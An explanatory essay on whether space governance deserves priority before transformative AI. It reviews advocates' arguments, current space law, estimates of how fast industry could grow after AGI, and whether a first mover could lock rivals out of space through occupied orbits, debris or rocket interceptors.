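# Space governance as a priority in preparing for transformative AI

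## What are the advocates proposing, and what rules exist today?

Space governance is the set of laws, norms and institutions that regulate what countries and companies do beyond Earth. The term has mostly covered satellites, debris, weapons in orbit and, more recently, mining on the Moon. Since about 2020, a small group of writers has extended the term to the question of who should control the rest of the Solar System, and eventually other stars, if people or their machines become able to use them on a large scale.

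The advocates argue that advanced AI could speed up research and manufacturing so much that resources in space that now look centuries away come within reach in years. Whoever got there first could take a large share and might never have to give it back. The advocates want negotiations to start soon because terms would be easier to agree on before anyone can take anything.

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. An *intelligence explosion* is a period in which AI speeds up research, including AI research, so much that decades of progress take years or less. An *industrial explosion* is very fast growth in physical production once AI and robots replace human labor in making more factories and robots, so that the supply of workers no longer limits output. The *cosmic endowment* is all the matter and energy beyond Earth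 that a civilization starting here could ever reach and use.

### How AI became the reason to hurry

Tobias Baumann, a researcher whose main concern is preventing vast suffering in the future, made an early version of the case in January 2020. He thought it possible that humanity would start settling other planets within the next few centuries, and he wanted to act early because of distance rather than AI. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, so a message and its reply take over eight years, and no court on Earth could do much about a settlement there. Rules might have to be built into each colony from the start. Baumann discussed transformative AI mainly as an objection, since it might arrive soon, start the expansion itself and make existing laws irrelevant. He answered that laws and institutions might well outlast the change, particularly if it came gradually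 and left power spread among many actors.

Fin Moorhouse, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, made the case in 2022 in *Space governance*, an 80,000 Hours profile for people seeking careers with social impact (since updated to mid-2025). He describes two ways that wide settlement could begin this century. In the slow scenario, people spread to self-sustaining settlements over a hundred years or more, and an early founding document might shape those settlements as the US Constitution has shaped a country whose population has since grown more than a hundredfold. He concedes in a footnote that constitutions rarely last that long. In the fast scenario, small self-replicating probes leave Earth in a short burst and build settlements by following the instructions they carry. Whoever writes those instructions may fix the settlements' values for billions of years.

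AI is the development most likely to bring about the fast scenario, according to another footnote. Elsewhere in the profile, AI is a reason against working on space governance, much as it was for Baumann. Transformative AI would probably arrive before any large settlement and would upend politics, so someone worried about the long run might do better to work on AI directly.

Three years later, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) took that objection as its premise. It starts by comparing the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and models become about ten times more efficient at using it, so the amount of work AI can do at a given level of ability grows roughly 25-fold a year (2.5 × 10). This matters little while AI cannot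 do most of what researchers do. Once AI research effort matches the human total and keeps growing at close to that pace, the combined total rises very steeply.

On their model, fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold, or nearly double every year. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it reaches parity with human effort, or about ten-million-fold over a decade. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold because experiments, equipment and drug trials would slow some fields, but they still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

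Those numbers leave a large margin for error, but nearly all of it applies to what happens after AI reaches parity with human researchers. The 25-fold figure measures the supply of AI labor, not whether that labor can do a researcher's job. MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity is likely within two decades, based on benchmark trends that they acknowledge leave out much of what research involves.

If they are right, people would also have to make a century's worth of political decisions in those ten years. The most important would concern what they call *grand challenges*, developments whose handling strongly affects how well the future goes. Their list includes AI takeover, new weapons of mass destruction, extreme concentration of power, the rights of digital minds, and space governance. They point out that many of these problems are not about AI itself, just as most of the troubles of the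 Industrial Revolution were not about steam engines. AI only means that people have to deal with these problems sooner.

The 2025 version makes a more urgent case than Baumann's, but it depends on a forecast of rapid AI progress. Baumann's version still holds if progress stalls, though it then gives little reason to hurry. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that much of the preparation has little downside if an intelligence explosion never comes. This is fair for research and drafting, but less obviously so for restrictions that would bind a space industry in the meantime.

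### The Solar System and the stars

The debate over space governance concerns two very different sets of resources. The first is in the Solar System and includes the metals and other materials of the Moon, planets and asteroids, and above all sunlight, of which less than a billionth reaches Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare an early leader in acquiring these resources to Russia, which expanded its territory about fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology. That land still adds to Russia's power. A country or company that took the best offworld resources could end up with a far larger industrial base than everyone else's without using force or making anyone poorer in absolute terms.

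The other prize is the rest of the reachable universe. By their figures, about 10 billion galaxies are reachable in principle, each with around 100 billion stars, or some 10²¹ stars in all. Launching probes to them would take little energy. Accelerating one kilogram to 99% of the speed of light takes about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules, so sending a one-kilogram probe to each galaxy would take about 5.5 × 10²⁷ joules, which the Sun gives off in roughly fifteen seconds. This is a theoretical minimum that leaves out losses in the launching system and the energy needed to slow down on arrival. The probes would carry information and enough machinery to start a civilization, but no living people. Most of these galaxies would take some 30 billion years to reach, but the decisions that settle their fate could all be made during the launch period.

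Governments and companies already argue over lunar and asteroid mining, where they have money at stake, but hardly anyone in government is thinking about other stars. Advocates see this as an opportunity, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a clause on missions beyond the Solar System might get into a new treaty without objection. 80,000 Hours gives a reason to expect this. Any particular nation is less likely than humanity as a whole to survive into the far future, so nations should discount distant gains heavily and may be willing to sign them away as a gesture of good will. But a promise made when nobody cares about its subject may not hold once somebody does, and Moorhouse leaves open whether such agreements would last long enough to matter.

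### Sharing, waiting, and deciding how to decide

People who call for "rules for space" may mean sharing agreements, temporary bans on expansion, or procedures for deciding later. Someone can support one of these and oppose the others.

A sharing agreement settles who gets what. The main example in MacAskill and Moorhouse is a deal between the United States and China, made before either knows which will be first to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Each would promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it won. They think a guaranteed 20% of the total is worth more to each side than a 20% chance of everything. Their example concerns power and resources in general. Applied to space, it would mean dividing up asteroids, orbits and sunlight, or the income from them. In his profile, Moorhouse makes the milder suggestion that clear rules for distributing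 exceptionally large windfalls might do some good. He argues that forcing companies to share everything they extract would leave them little reason to go to space.

A temporary ban sets only when expansion may begin. It could limit the number of objects sent into orbit, the use of resources elsewhere in the Solar System, or any activity beyond it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that such limits could take the form of an *if-then agreement*, a commitment that takes effect only when a stated trigger is met. They suggest that the trigger could be the start of an intelligence explosion or the growth of the space economy to 1% of the size of Earth's. A temporary ban on sending probes to settle other stars would give people time to think about settlement with the help of superintelligent advisers.

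Triggers are appealing because a government can sign without giving up anything today. But somebody has to certify that the trigger has been met, and the size of the space economy is much easier to audit than the start of an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one possible sign of that start is AI having automated half the labor of machine learning researchers. Outsiders would struggle to check this without the AI companies' cooperation.

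Some proposals specify whose consent is needed, but leave open how space resources are shared and when they are used. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention requiring UN approval before anyone claims or uses space resources, and a high degree of international consensus before any mission leaves the Solar System. In 2020, Baumann sketched several such arrangements: property rights subject to a veto if enough other parties consider a use malicious, permits for particular uses, similar to planning permission, or a commons under shared democratic control. 80,000 Hours adds a requirement that uncrewed spacecraft be able to receive and act on later messages from Earth, which would allow such procedures to remain effective after launch.

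In practice these categories overlap. A strict consensus rule works as a ban if one large state can withhold its consent forever, and a ban with no agreed way of ending it is an incomplete procedure that leaves the hard part undecided. The categories also rest on different worries. Someone who fears that people today know far too little to divide up a galaxy will favor a pause over fixed shares, which would seem reckless. Someone who expects the eventual winner to ignore committees will want the shares written down early and some means of enforcing them.

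### The law as it stands

These proposals would build on existing law, including the Outer Space Treaty, which has been in force since 1967. Article II establishes the principle of *non-appropriation*: no nation may appropriate outer space or a celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. But the treaty does not define "national appropriation" or make clear whether a company may own what it digs up. Article VI makes states internationally responsible for their national activities in space, both public and private, and requires them to authorize and continually supervise private ones. Under Article VIII, the state that registers a space object, called the *state of registry*, keeps jurisdiction and control over it, a rule now relevant to computers in orbit.

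Negotiators tried to fill the gap in the rules on resources with the 1979 Moon Agreement. It defines the Moon's natural resources as the "common heritage of mankind" and calls for an international regime to govern mining when mining is about to become feasible. No major spacefaring nation has ratified the agreement.

Some governments have since passed their own laws on ownership. A 2015 US law gives American citizens and companies property rights in the resources they obtain in space, and Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have similar laws. Defenders argue that these laws are consistent with Article II because they grant ownership of the extracted material, not the ground it came from.

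The Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles for exploring the Moon and beyond, take the same side. Signatories affirm that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation. Eight countries signed in October 2020. NASA counted 60 signatories in January and 78 when Vietnam signed on 28 October 2026. The principles are non-binding. *Artemis Accords Reach Another Milestone with Portugal* (2026) notes that they apply only to governments' civil activities, so they don't cover companies or armed forces. China has its own grouping, built around a planned lunar research station. The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), where states negotiate space rules, has a working group on the law of space resources, which 80,000 Hours describes as slow-moving.

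## How soon after transformative AI could space industry grow large?

Several steps separate AI that can do a researcher's job from industry that uses a noticeable share of the Sun's light. AI would have to speed up research and learn to run robots well, and robots would have to take over manufacturing. Rockets would then have to carry a starter factory to the Moon or an asteroid, where it would build more factories using local rock and sunlight. The most striking numbers in this literature describe only the last step.

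### When the clock starts

Forecasts of when AI will match people at most mental work differ by decades. At the early end, The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave about a 30% chance by 2027, and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, that an AI system will build its own successor with no human involvement. In July 2026, the estimate for the first general AI system on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reported a median of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), assuming such AI arrives before 2100. It used a demanding definition, under which the AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In another 2026 report, the institute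 said recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

### From software to factories

Binder (2026) gives an unusually explicit estimate of how fast production could grow after AGI in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. He assumes AI that can do all the remote work people do, at a competitive cost. He argues that such AI could also run machines, since industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for half a century and lacked only a competent controller. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

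His growth rate comes from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and from companion tables of the buildings and equipment each industry holds. He treats robots and chips as goods like any others, so the economy can manufacture its own workers. He then uses John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow.

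In a simplified model with a single industry, let *s* be the share of a year's output left over after replacing used materials and worn-out machinery, and let *k* be the value of the machinery needed per unit of yearly output. If the whole surplus goes into new machinery, output grows at a rate of *s*/*k*. With invented values of *s* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.7, output grows at a rate of about 0.7 a year and doubles in about a year.

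Binder's real tables also give a doubling time of roughly one year. The doubling time stays well under two years when he adds construction delays, and is 20 months if only half of output is reinvested. Making robots and chips ten times more expensive barely changes it. On his account, today's economy grows slowly because extra factories are useless without workers to staff them, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce.

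That pace applies to an economy that has already automated. If AI of this kind appeared today, Binder expects total output to take several years to double the first time, because the machine tools used to make robots are scarce. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in another two. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect a fairly gradual start, since people would have to help build the first capable robots.

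Robot production would have to grow much faster than it does today to reach tens of millions within a few years of AI's arrival, as Binder expects. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, output doubles about every three years on average across all types of robot. The supply of high-precision reducers (gearboxes used in robot joints) caps humanoid production at roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output, which implies that current output is near 17,000. Growing from 17,000 to 17 million would take ten doublings, or 30 years at today's average pace.

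The comparison is a little unfair to Binder, because he also counts robotic arms and self-driving excavators, and because Epoch AI expects the cap to rise as suppliers respond. But output cannot climb far above its current trend until new robot factories open.

Estimates of doublings in months or weeks depend more on technology that nobody has built. MacAskill and Moorhouse think output could double "every few years or even months", based on how fast manufacturers now produce factories and robots. They cite living things as proof that physical systems can copy themselves in days or weeks. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases: people doing physical work under AI direction, then machines that reproduce without people, then atomically precise manufacturing, which would build products molecule by molecule.

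Growth might also speed up, because more output pays for more robot labor, which produces more output. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from the research group where MacAskill and Davidson work, illustrates this with the equation *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is starting output and *k* is a constant. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three months, and output in the equation becomes infinite after two years.

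No physical quantity does that, so the equation can describe a period of accelerating growth but not where the growth ends. Forethought uses it to compare countries rather than to predict dates, and acknowledges that most economists do not expect human-level AI to accelerate growth much.

### Getting a factory off Earth

Fast growth would not push industry into space immediately, because industry still has room to grow on Earth. Humanity uses energy equal to roughly 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the planet. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that capturing the sunlight on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would supply a hundred times present consumption, enough for energy use to double six or seven times.

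Waste heat sets a harder limit on industry on Earth. By one estimate, fusion plants releasing half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth would warm the planet by tens of degrees. That much power is about 12 doublings above today's energy use, and harmful warming would begin sooner. If energy use doubled every year, heavy industry would need to move off Earth after about a decade. A government that wanted space resources for strategic reasons could move earlier, whether or not its lead over rivals would last.

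A space industry that starts early will have to pay for launch. SpaceX has listed a Falcon 9 flight at about $70 million. The rocket lifts 17 to 23 tonnes to low Earth orbit, which works out to $3,000 to $4,000 a kilogram. SpaceX designed its much larger Starship to lift more than 100 tonnes and to reuse both stages, and companies that hope to run data centers in orbit are counting on the lower prices this could bring. By October 2025, Starship had made eleven test flights and released dummy satellites, but had put no working payload into orbit. To land on the Moon, it would also need a series of tanker flights to refuel it in space, and SpaceX had not by then transferred fuel between ships.

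Launch prices matter less if the first cargo is small. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, eds., 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, describes a lunar factory designed to copy itself within a year. Its "seed" would weigh 100 tonnes, including 12 tonnes of paving robots, 4.4 tonnes of mining robots and 4 tonnes of robots for assembly and repair. Freitas (1981) thought such a factory was feasible with the automation available at the time.

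According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the study's sample task was to make a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon. A 100-tonne plant that could not copy itself would need 6,000 years. If the plant and its copies spent the first twelve years only replicating, doubling in number every year, there would be 4,096 plants, which could make the cells in another eighteen months.

The main obstacle is *closure*, the share of its own parts that a factory can make. *Are self replicating machines feasible* explains that full closure requires a factory to make every component of itself and every tool needed to make those components. Chips are the hardest components to make because the machines that produce them are heavy and intricate. Importing chips from Earth keeps the seed factory light, but the imports must then grow as fast as the industry. A factory that makes 99% of its own mass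 still needs a tonne from Earth for every hundred tonnes it adds, which is easy to supply at first but impractical after a dozen doublings.

Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, get around this by starting with machines too simple to copy themselves. The first set weighs about 7.7 tonnes and includes excavators, chemical plants, a metals refinery, a solar cell maker, 3D printers and three humanoid robots. It digs 20 kilograms of lunar soil an hour. These machines build a second generation that is cruder and 2.5 times as heavy, because the alloys they can make from lunar soil are poor, but later generations improve.

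Operators on Earth steer the robots at first, despite a round-trip signal delay of about 2.5 seconds, and the robots gradually take over. The last four of the six generations make 90%, 95%, 99% and finally all of their own electronics. In the slow version of the plan, 12 tonnes of cargo landed over about 20 years become 156 tonnes of equipment with 60 robots. In the fast version, 41 tonnes become up to 40,000 tonnes with as many as 100,000 robots. At Falcon 9 prices, putting 41 tonnes into low Earth orbit would cost under $165 million. Landing it on the Moon would cost many times more, since most of the mass leaving Earth would be propellant and landers.

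The results depend heavily on printing speed and access to sunlight. Metzger and colleagues assume printers that each make half a kilogram of parts an hour, while commercial printers of the time managed 0.10 to 0.15. At that speed, each generation could take ten years to build the next, and the program would last half a century or more. They expect that casting parts in molds would solve this problem. Limited sunlight is harder to overcome. If the machines can run for 40% of the lunar day-night cycle rather than 70%, the final industry is less than a tenth as large. They call their assessment very rough, and it leaves out the cost of developing the technology and paying the operators.

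Transformative AI would replace the operators on Earth, and it might design faster printers or a simpler chip plant. But it could not shorten the lunar night, and it would still need to test how machines wear in dust and vacuum, where a failed test may require another launch.

Travel time adds further delay. Metzger and colleagues propose sending six ships from the Moon to Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt, with 72 tonnes of equipment and about 1,400 tonnes of propellant. The lowest-energy route takes about fifteen months. NASA's MESSENGER spacecraft took more than six years to enter orbit around Mercury.

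Governments also have to allow this growth. Binder doubts that bans on automation would hold, because the work would move to whichever state or country permitted it. But heavy rockets are harder to move than factories. Few countries can launch them, and each must authorize its own companies' missions, so a handful of governments could delay the first seed for years.

### Mercury in 31 years

The best-known calculation of what might come next is in *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013). They were studying why humanity sees no aliens, and wanted to show how easily a civilization could spread between galaxies. In their scenario, machines take Mercury apart and turn it into a *Dyson swarm*, a cloud of mirrors and solar collectors around the Sun. The collectors beam back power for mining, and the mined metal becomes more collectors.

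"Eternity in Six Hours" models dismantling Mercury to build solar collectors, starting with one square kilometer of panels on the planet. It assumes that collectors deliver a third of the energy they catch, that a tenth of that energy goes into launching material off the planet, that half of Mercury's mass is usable, and that turning material into working collectors in the right orbits takes five years. On these assumptions, dismantling the planet takes 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years.

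Sunlight at Mercury's distance carries about 9,000 watts per square meter, so the first array delivers 3 gigawatts and uses 0.3 gigawatts of that to lift material. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 megajoules, so the array lifts 33 kilograms a second, or around 5 million tonnes in five years. Half of that material makes about 670 square kilometers of new collectors at 3.9 kilograms per square meter. By this rough estimate, the array grows some 670-fold in every five-year cycle, and six cycles are enough to surround the Sun.

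In this calculation, only energy and the five-year delay limit growth. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the excavators, launchers and collector factories also multiply 670-fold each cycle. Their initial operation on Mercury lifts 33 kilograms a second, or about 120 tonnes an hour, which is 6,000 times what the first set of lunar equipment in Metzger and colleagues' plan can dig. The 31 years do not include the time needed to build that initial operation.

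Armstrong and Sandberg do not forecast when that would be. They use a method they call exploratory engineering, working out what known physics allows and future engineers could plausibly achieve. They expect the necessary AI and self-copying machines "over the next few millennia", and say estimating when such machines will exist is much harder than showing they are possible.

"Eternity in Six Hours" estimates that a Dyson swarm, once finished, could launch two 15-tonne fusion-powered probes to each of about 760 million galaxies in six hours if all its power went into the launches. The probes would travel at 80% of the speed of light. Probes that brake with antimatter could reach about 4 billion galaxies, and launching them would take under two and a half hours. Both launch times depend on a self-copying payload of 30 grams, for which acorns are the nearest precedent. With a 500-tonne payload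 based on a design from 1980, the fusion launch would take 11,400 years.

### Forty-four doublings

A simpler calculation gives much shorter times. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. The ratio is about 1.9 × 10¹³, or roughly 2⁴⁴, so humanity's energy use would have to double about 44 times to match the Sun's output. If energy use grows in step with physical output, the total time depends only on how long each doubling of physical output takes.

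| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Time to 100 times today's energy use | Time to the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | Recent history, according to Forethought | about 200 years | about 1,300 years |
| 2 years | Binder, upper end if the economy gives up fossil fuels | about 13 years | 88 years |
| 1 year | Binder, main estimate | under 7 years | 44 years |
| 1 month | Fast end of the range in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | under 7 months | under 4 years |

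The four-year figure is a lower bound that no real project could come near. At one doubling a month, industry would have to grow more than 30,000-fold while the first ships to Ceres were still on their way. Armstrong and Sandberg's five-year processing delay alone is longer than the whole period. The 44-year figure is also unrealistic, though less so, because it assumes that industry doubles every year from the first day, with no pause when it moves from a planet full of suppliers to places that have none.

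The engineering estimates add up to a slower but more believable schedule. Lunar industry would take about two decades to become self-sufficient, and Mercury would take another three decades once it had a large base. Substantial space industry would then arrive some 20 to 25 years after AI can run it, and use of the Sun's whole output after around 60 years, if nearly everything works. Faster research could shorten the lunar stage considerably, and advocates who predict years rather than decades have to assume that it will. But the first landing may matter more to rule-makers than the finished industry, and a determined government could land 8 tonnes of machinery on the Moon long before the machinery paid for itself.

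### The case for slow growth

Many economists would reject the argument's premise of rapid growth on Earth. Binder mentions a Nobel laureate's widely cited estimate that AI will add about 1% to US output over a decade, but objects that it assumes AI stays at its 2023 abilities. The stronger case for slow growth can be made even if AI keeps improving, because production needs many inputs at once and the scarcest one limits how fast output can grow.

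If people must still do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen can move to it, and output can grow 20-fold before it stalls for lack of people. Binder accepts this but replies that someone will probably have automated the last task by then. But a 20-fold increase is only a little over four doublings. The other forty doublings depend on automating that last task, and the last tasks to be automated are likely to be the hardest.

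Demand for goods could also stop growing. As goods get cheaper, people spend more of their income on services like care and teaching, which they may want from a human, and those services become expensive relative to goods. Investors build factories to sell things, so they may see little reason to double output again when most goods are nearly free. Binder answers that he is counting machines and materials, whatever their price, and that countries and companies would keep reinvesting to keep up with their rivals. He may be right, but then the industrial explosion depends on something like an arms race, which governments can sometimes agree to limit.

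Historical growth rates also support the skeptics. A 1982 piece in *Space Solar Power Review* objected that the lunar plans of the time required faster growth than any economy had ever achieved. Its best example was Japan, which had grown at about 10% a year (doubling every seven years), and some economists thought even that was possible only because Japan did not have to invent the technology it used. The piece suggested that human productivity set the limit. Robots might remove that limit, but nobody knows how much faster industry could then grow before reaching another.

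Binder considers slow adoption a minor matter, since a few years' delay is small compared with the uncertainty over whether human-level AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. This is reasonable if the question is whether an industrial explosion will happen. But a few extra years could give diplomats the time they need to conclude a treaty.

Engineers object more specifically that Binder's yearly doubling describes 402 industries that supply one another on a planet with air, water and roads, while the first lunar set has nine kinds of machine. The tables are good evidence about those industries, but nobody has comparable data for the lunar machines. If a part breaks that the lunar factory cannot make, the work that depends on it stops until a ship brings a replacement. Metzger and colleagues allow for breakdowns by retiring most machines after one generation, which covers ordinary wear but not a design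 flaw that disables every copy at once.

Much of this could be tested on Earth for far less than the cost of a Moon program. Nobody has built a robotic facility that can make a complete copy of itself from sunlight and ore on site, with no outside supplies. Building one would be strong evidence for the fast estimates.

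## Could the first mover in space shut out everyone else?

A head start in space is a reason to hurry only if it lasts. If a country that arrives ten years late can still catch up, governments can wait to see who gets ahead and bargain then. So the advocates' argument holds only if the *first mover*, the first country, company or coalition to gain large-scale industry in space, can keep what it takes. Military planners often assume that moving first brings an advantage. McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas complain in *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain* that planners and even senior leaders use the term without first explaining what they mean.

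### What a lead on Earth becomes in space

In August 2025, Tom Davidson of Forethought examined whether one country could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate the whole world, just by outgrowing everyone else economically. Such a country would not have to attack anyone or break any international norm.

He starts with growth on Earth. If AI and robots make large economies grow faster than small ones, the largest pulls away. The United States produces about 25% of world output, which is not enough, because the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson thinks AI could lift the American share above half. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (An eightfold rise in the ratio of American to foreign output, from 1:3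 to 8:3, gives roughly that figure.)

Technology spreads, which makes it hard for a leader to outgrow the rest of the world. Followers can copy what the leader has to invent, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States. American AI companies would earn more by helping German factories build robots, for example, than by refusing, and those robots would then be in Germany. Davidson concludes that a leader could outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading, and he does not know whether any government would make one.

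Davidson's second argument, "Grabbing New Resources", concerns space. A follower who copies a solar collector gains little if someone else already occupies the places to put it. Earth catches sunlight over a disc of radius *R* = 6,371 km. At Earth's distance from the Sun, *d* = 149.6 million km, sunlight has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth's share is π*R*²/4π*d*² = (*R*/2*d*)², or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ (one part in 2.2 billion), which Davidson rounds to a billionth. A country that took the rest of the Solar System would control more than 99.9% of all resources and could plausibly go on to control whatever lies beyond.

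Davidson is unsure whether a country could take that much without already dominating the world economy. One with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, particularly if other countries anticipated this and sent their own machines. Expanding into space would then make countries' existing shares permanent. He imagines a United States that produces 90% of world output because it has better technology. If it stayed on Earth, it would eventually run out of things to invent and other countries would catch up. If it took 90% of the Solar System while it was still ahead, it would keep that share after losing its technological lead. So unless the race for space is winner-takes-all, a country could use space only to entrench dominance it already had.

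Some signs suggest that the early shares would not be proportional to national output. In Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026), Davidson and former Forethought researcher Avi Parrack discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying. They also discuss what an early arrival might gain besides good orbits, such as more chances to test and redesign equipment, and access to materials in space that it would otherwise have to lift from Earth.

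The value of a head start depends on how fast industry doubles. Suppose two rivals' space industries each double every year, and one starts two years before the other. The leader stays four times as large and ends up with about 80% of the resources they divide. If industry doubles every month, a one-year head start makes the leader 4,096 times as large, and the follower gets almost nothing. Yearly doubling, which leaves the follower a substantial share, is better supported by evidence.

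### How well the comparison with Russia holds up

MacAskill and Moorhouse's comparison of an early leader in space with Russia is good in one respect. Nobody knows what the best asteroids will eventually be worth to whoever takes them, just as nobody knew what Siberia would be worth when Russia expanded into it. Russians went there largely for furs, and the oil and gas that now bring in much of the country's export income weren't discovered for centuries.

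But Russia sold Alaska in 1867 and lost far more land when the empire and later the Soviet Union broke up, so its territory is now about a quarter smaller than at its peak. It still has about 11% of the world's land, but produces roughly 2% of world output at market exchange rates. Russia's size has made it hard to conquer but has not made it dominant.

Advocates could fairly answer that Russia never had enough people to make full use of Siberia, whereas automated industry would supply its own labor. Their case is also stronger because nobody lives on the asteroids. Russia subdued many of Siberia's inhabitants by force, but a first mover there could expand for years without doing anything that looked like aggression. Russia's fiftyfold growth was also slow, at about one doubling every sixty years, which gave its neighbors generations to respond.

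### Taking the best places

*Lock-out* means keeping rivals out of space. Strategists have long argued that orbit confers power on Earth, as Everett Dolman did in his 2002 book *Astropolitik*. In *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (2026), Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse try to estimate what lock-out would cost, which they believe nobody had done before.

The paper calls the peaceful version *soft lock-out*. The first mover occupies scarce assets that have no good substitute, such as orbits, radio spectrum and lunar sites, which makes entry more expensive for everyone else. The paper focuses on filling useful orbital bands with data centers and taking the best sites on the Moon. In certain orbits, a solar panel collects five to seven times as much usable energy as a panel of the same size on the ground. The most attractive of these orbits follow the line between day and night,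 where satellites are almost always in sunlight, but only a limited number of satellites can share them safely. The best lunar sites are ridges near the poles that get sunlight for most of the month and lie close to craters containing ice. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids countries from claiming such a ridge, but it does not clearly oblige anyone to remove a solar farm from one.

Stone and colleagues estimate that all this would add $49–73 billion to a rival's costs, or 5–7% of the roughly $1 trillion it would take to build a space industry. A government prepared to spend that much would hardly give up over another 7%, and Stone and colleagues conclude that soft lock-out falls far short of excluding anyone.

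The dollar figure may still understate what a good site on the Moon is worth. In Metzger and colleagues' lunar plan, poorer sunlight shrank the final industry more than tenfold because every generation of machines lost working time. A latecomer could bring batteries or a reactor, or go to an asteroid instead. Each might cost little compared with a trillion dollars but take a few years, and in an industry that doubles every year, a three-year delay leaves the latecomer an eighth of the size it would have been.

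Forethought's earlier *Space Debris and Launch Denial* considers a cruder method, in which an actor fills low orbits with debris, or threatens to, so that nobody else can launch through them. Rockets now carry little shielding because collisions are unlikely. According to Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, they could carry much more, and the added weight would be large but manageable. A rocket also crosses the debris in minutes, while satellites stay in it for years, so the debris would mostly harm satellites, including the attacker's own. Stone and colleagues report that the strategy turned out to be ineffective.

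### Shooting down rockets

*Hard lock-out* uses force, and the paper takes this threat more seriously. Anything a rival wants to put in space must leave Earth on a rocket, which is bright, easy to detect and, for now, launched from a known place. The first mover would station interceptors in low orbit. When sensors detected the heat of a launch, an interceptor within range would fire its motor and ram the rocket before it reached space.

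Coverage makes this expensive. A satellite in low orbit circles Earth about every ninety minutes, while a rocket takes less than ten to reach orbit, so when a launch begins, most interceptors are too far away to reach the rocket in time. The owner has to buy many for every one in position. Stone and colleagues estimate that a system sized for today's fixed launch sites would cost $150–390 billion initially, or $0.6–1.6 trillion over twenty years. The twenty-year figure is about four times the initial one, which would be consistent with replacing the whole constellation every five years.

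The United States could afford that, and it is already pursuing something similar. Golden Dome, the Trump administration's missile defense program, is estimated to cost about $1.2 trillion over twenty years. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes space-based interceptors as the most contentious part of the program. These are satellites designed to ram ballistic missiles while their engines are still burning. A rocket carrying mining robots climbs much as a missile does, so if the interceptors work, the United States could acquire the means of hard lock-out without having decided to pursue it.

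The Air Force Secretary announced on 14 September 2026 that the United States has "on-orbit space control weapons" (Salter, 2026, *The tragedy of the orbital commons*). He declined to say how many or what kind, so outsiders cannot judge whether they could stop a launch.

Rivals could respond in several ways. Stone and colleagues consider overwhelming the interceptors with rapid launches, destroying them with anti-satellite weapons, and threatening war on Earth. Other options from the podcast are jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites. Rapid launches could work because each interceptor can hit only one rocket, so a salvo of cheap rockets could use up all the interceptors in range. A rival that also launched from ships or road vehicles would force the first mover to pay for a larger system than the one in the estimate.

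Satellites follow predictable paths, which makes them easier targets for anti-satellite weapons. In October 2026 a Russian satellite spent several days shadowing a commercial radar satellite, at times from within a few kilometers. Gilbert, Bazilian and Matisek (2026), in *The myth of the space Pearl Harbor*, take this as a sign of how hard it is to deter or coerce an adversary that can follow critical systems at little cost. They argue that future advantage in orbit will depend on an industrial base that can sustain launches through a long fight, and that a surprise first strike would decide little. This partly helps the first mover, because a country with nearly all the world's launch capacity should win a war of attrition in orbit if its launch sites survive. However, Gilbert and colleagues find American industry too consolidated and American military purchasing too slow.

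The threat of war is probably the strongest deterrent. Destroying a nuclear power's civilian rockets would be an act of war, and interceptors sized for a few launch sites would not stop hundreds of missiles fired at once. A system large enough to stop the missiles too would cancel the rival's nuclear deterrent, giving the rival a reason to attack before the system was finished. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but not use it, and explains why in the podcast.

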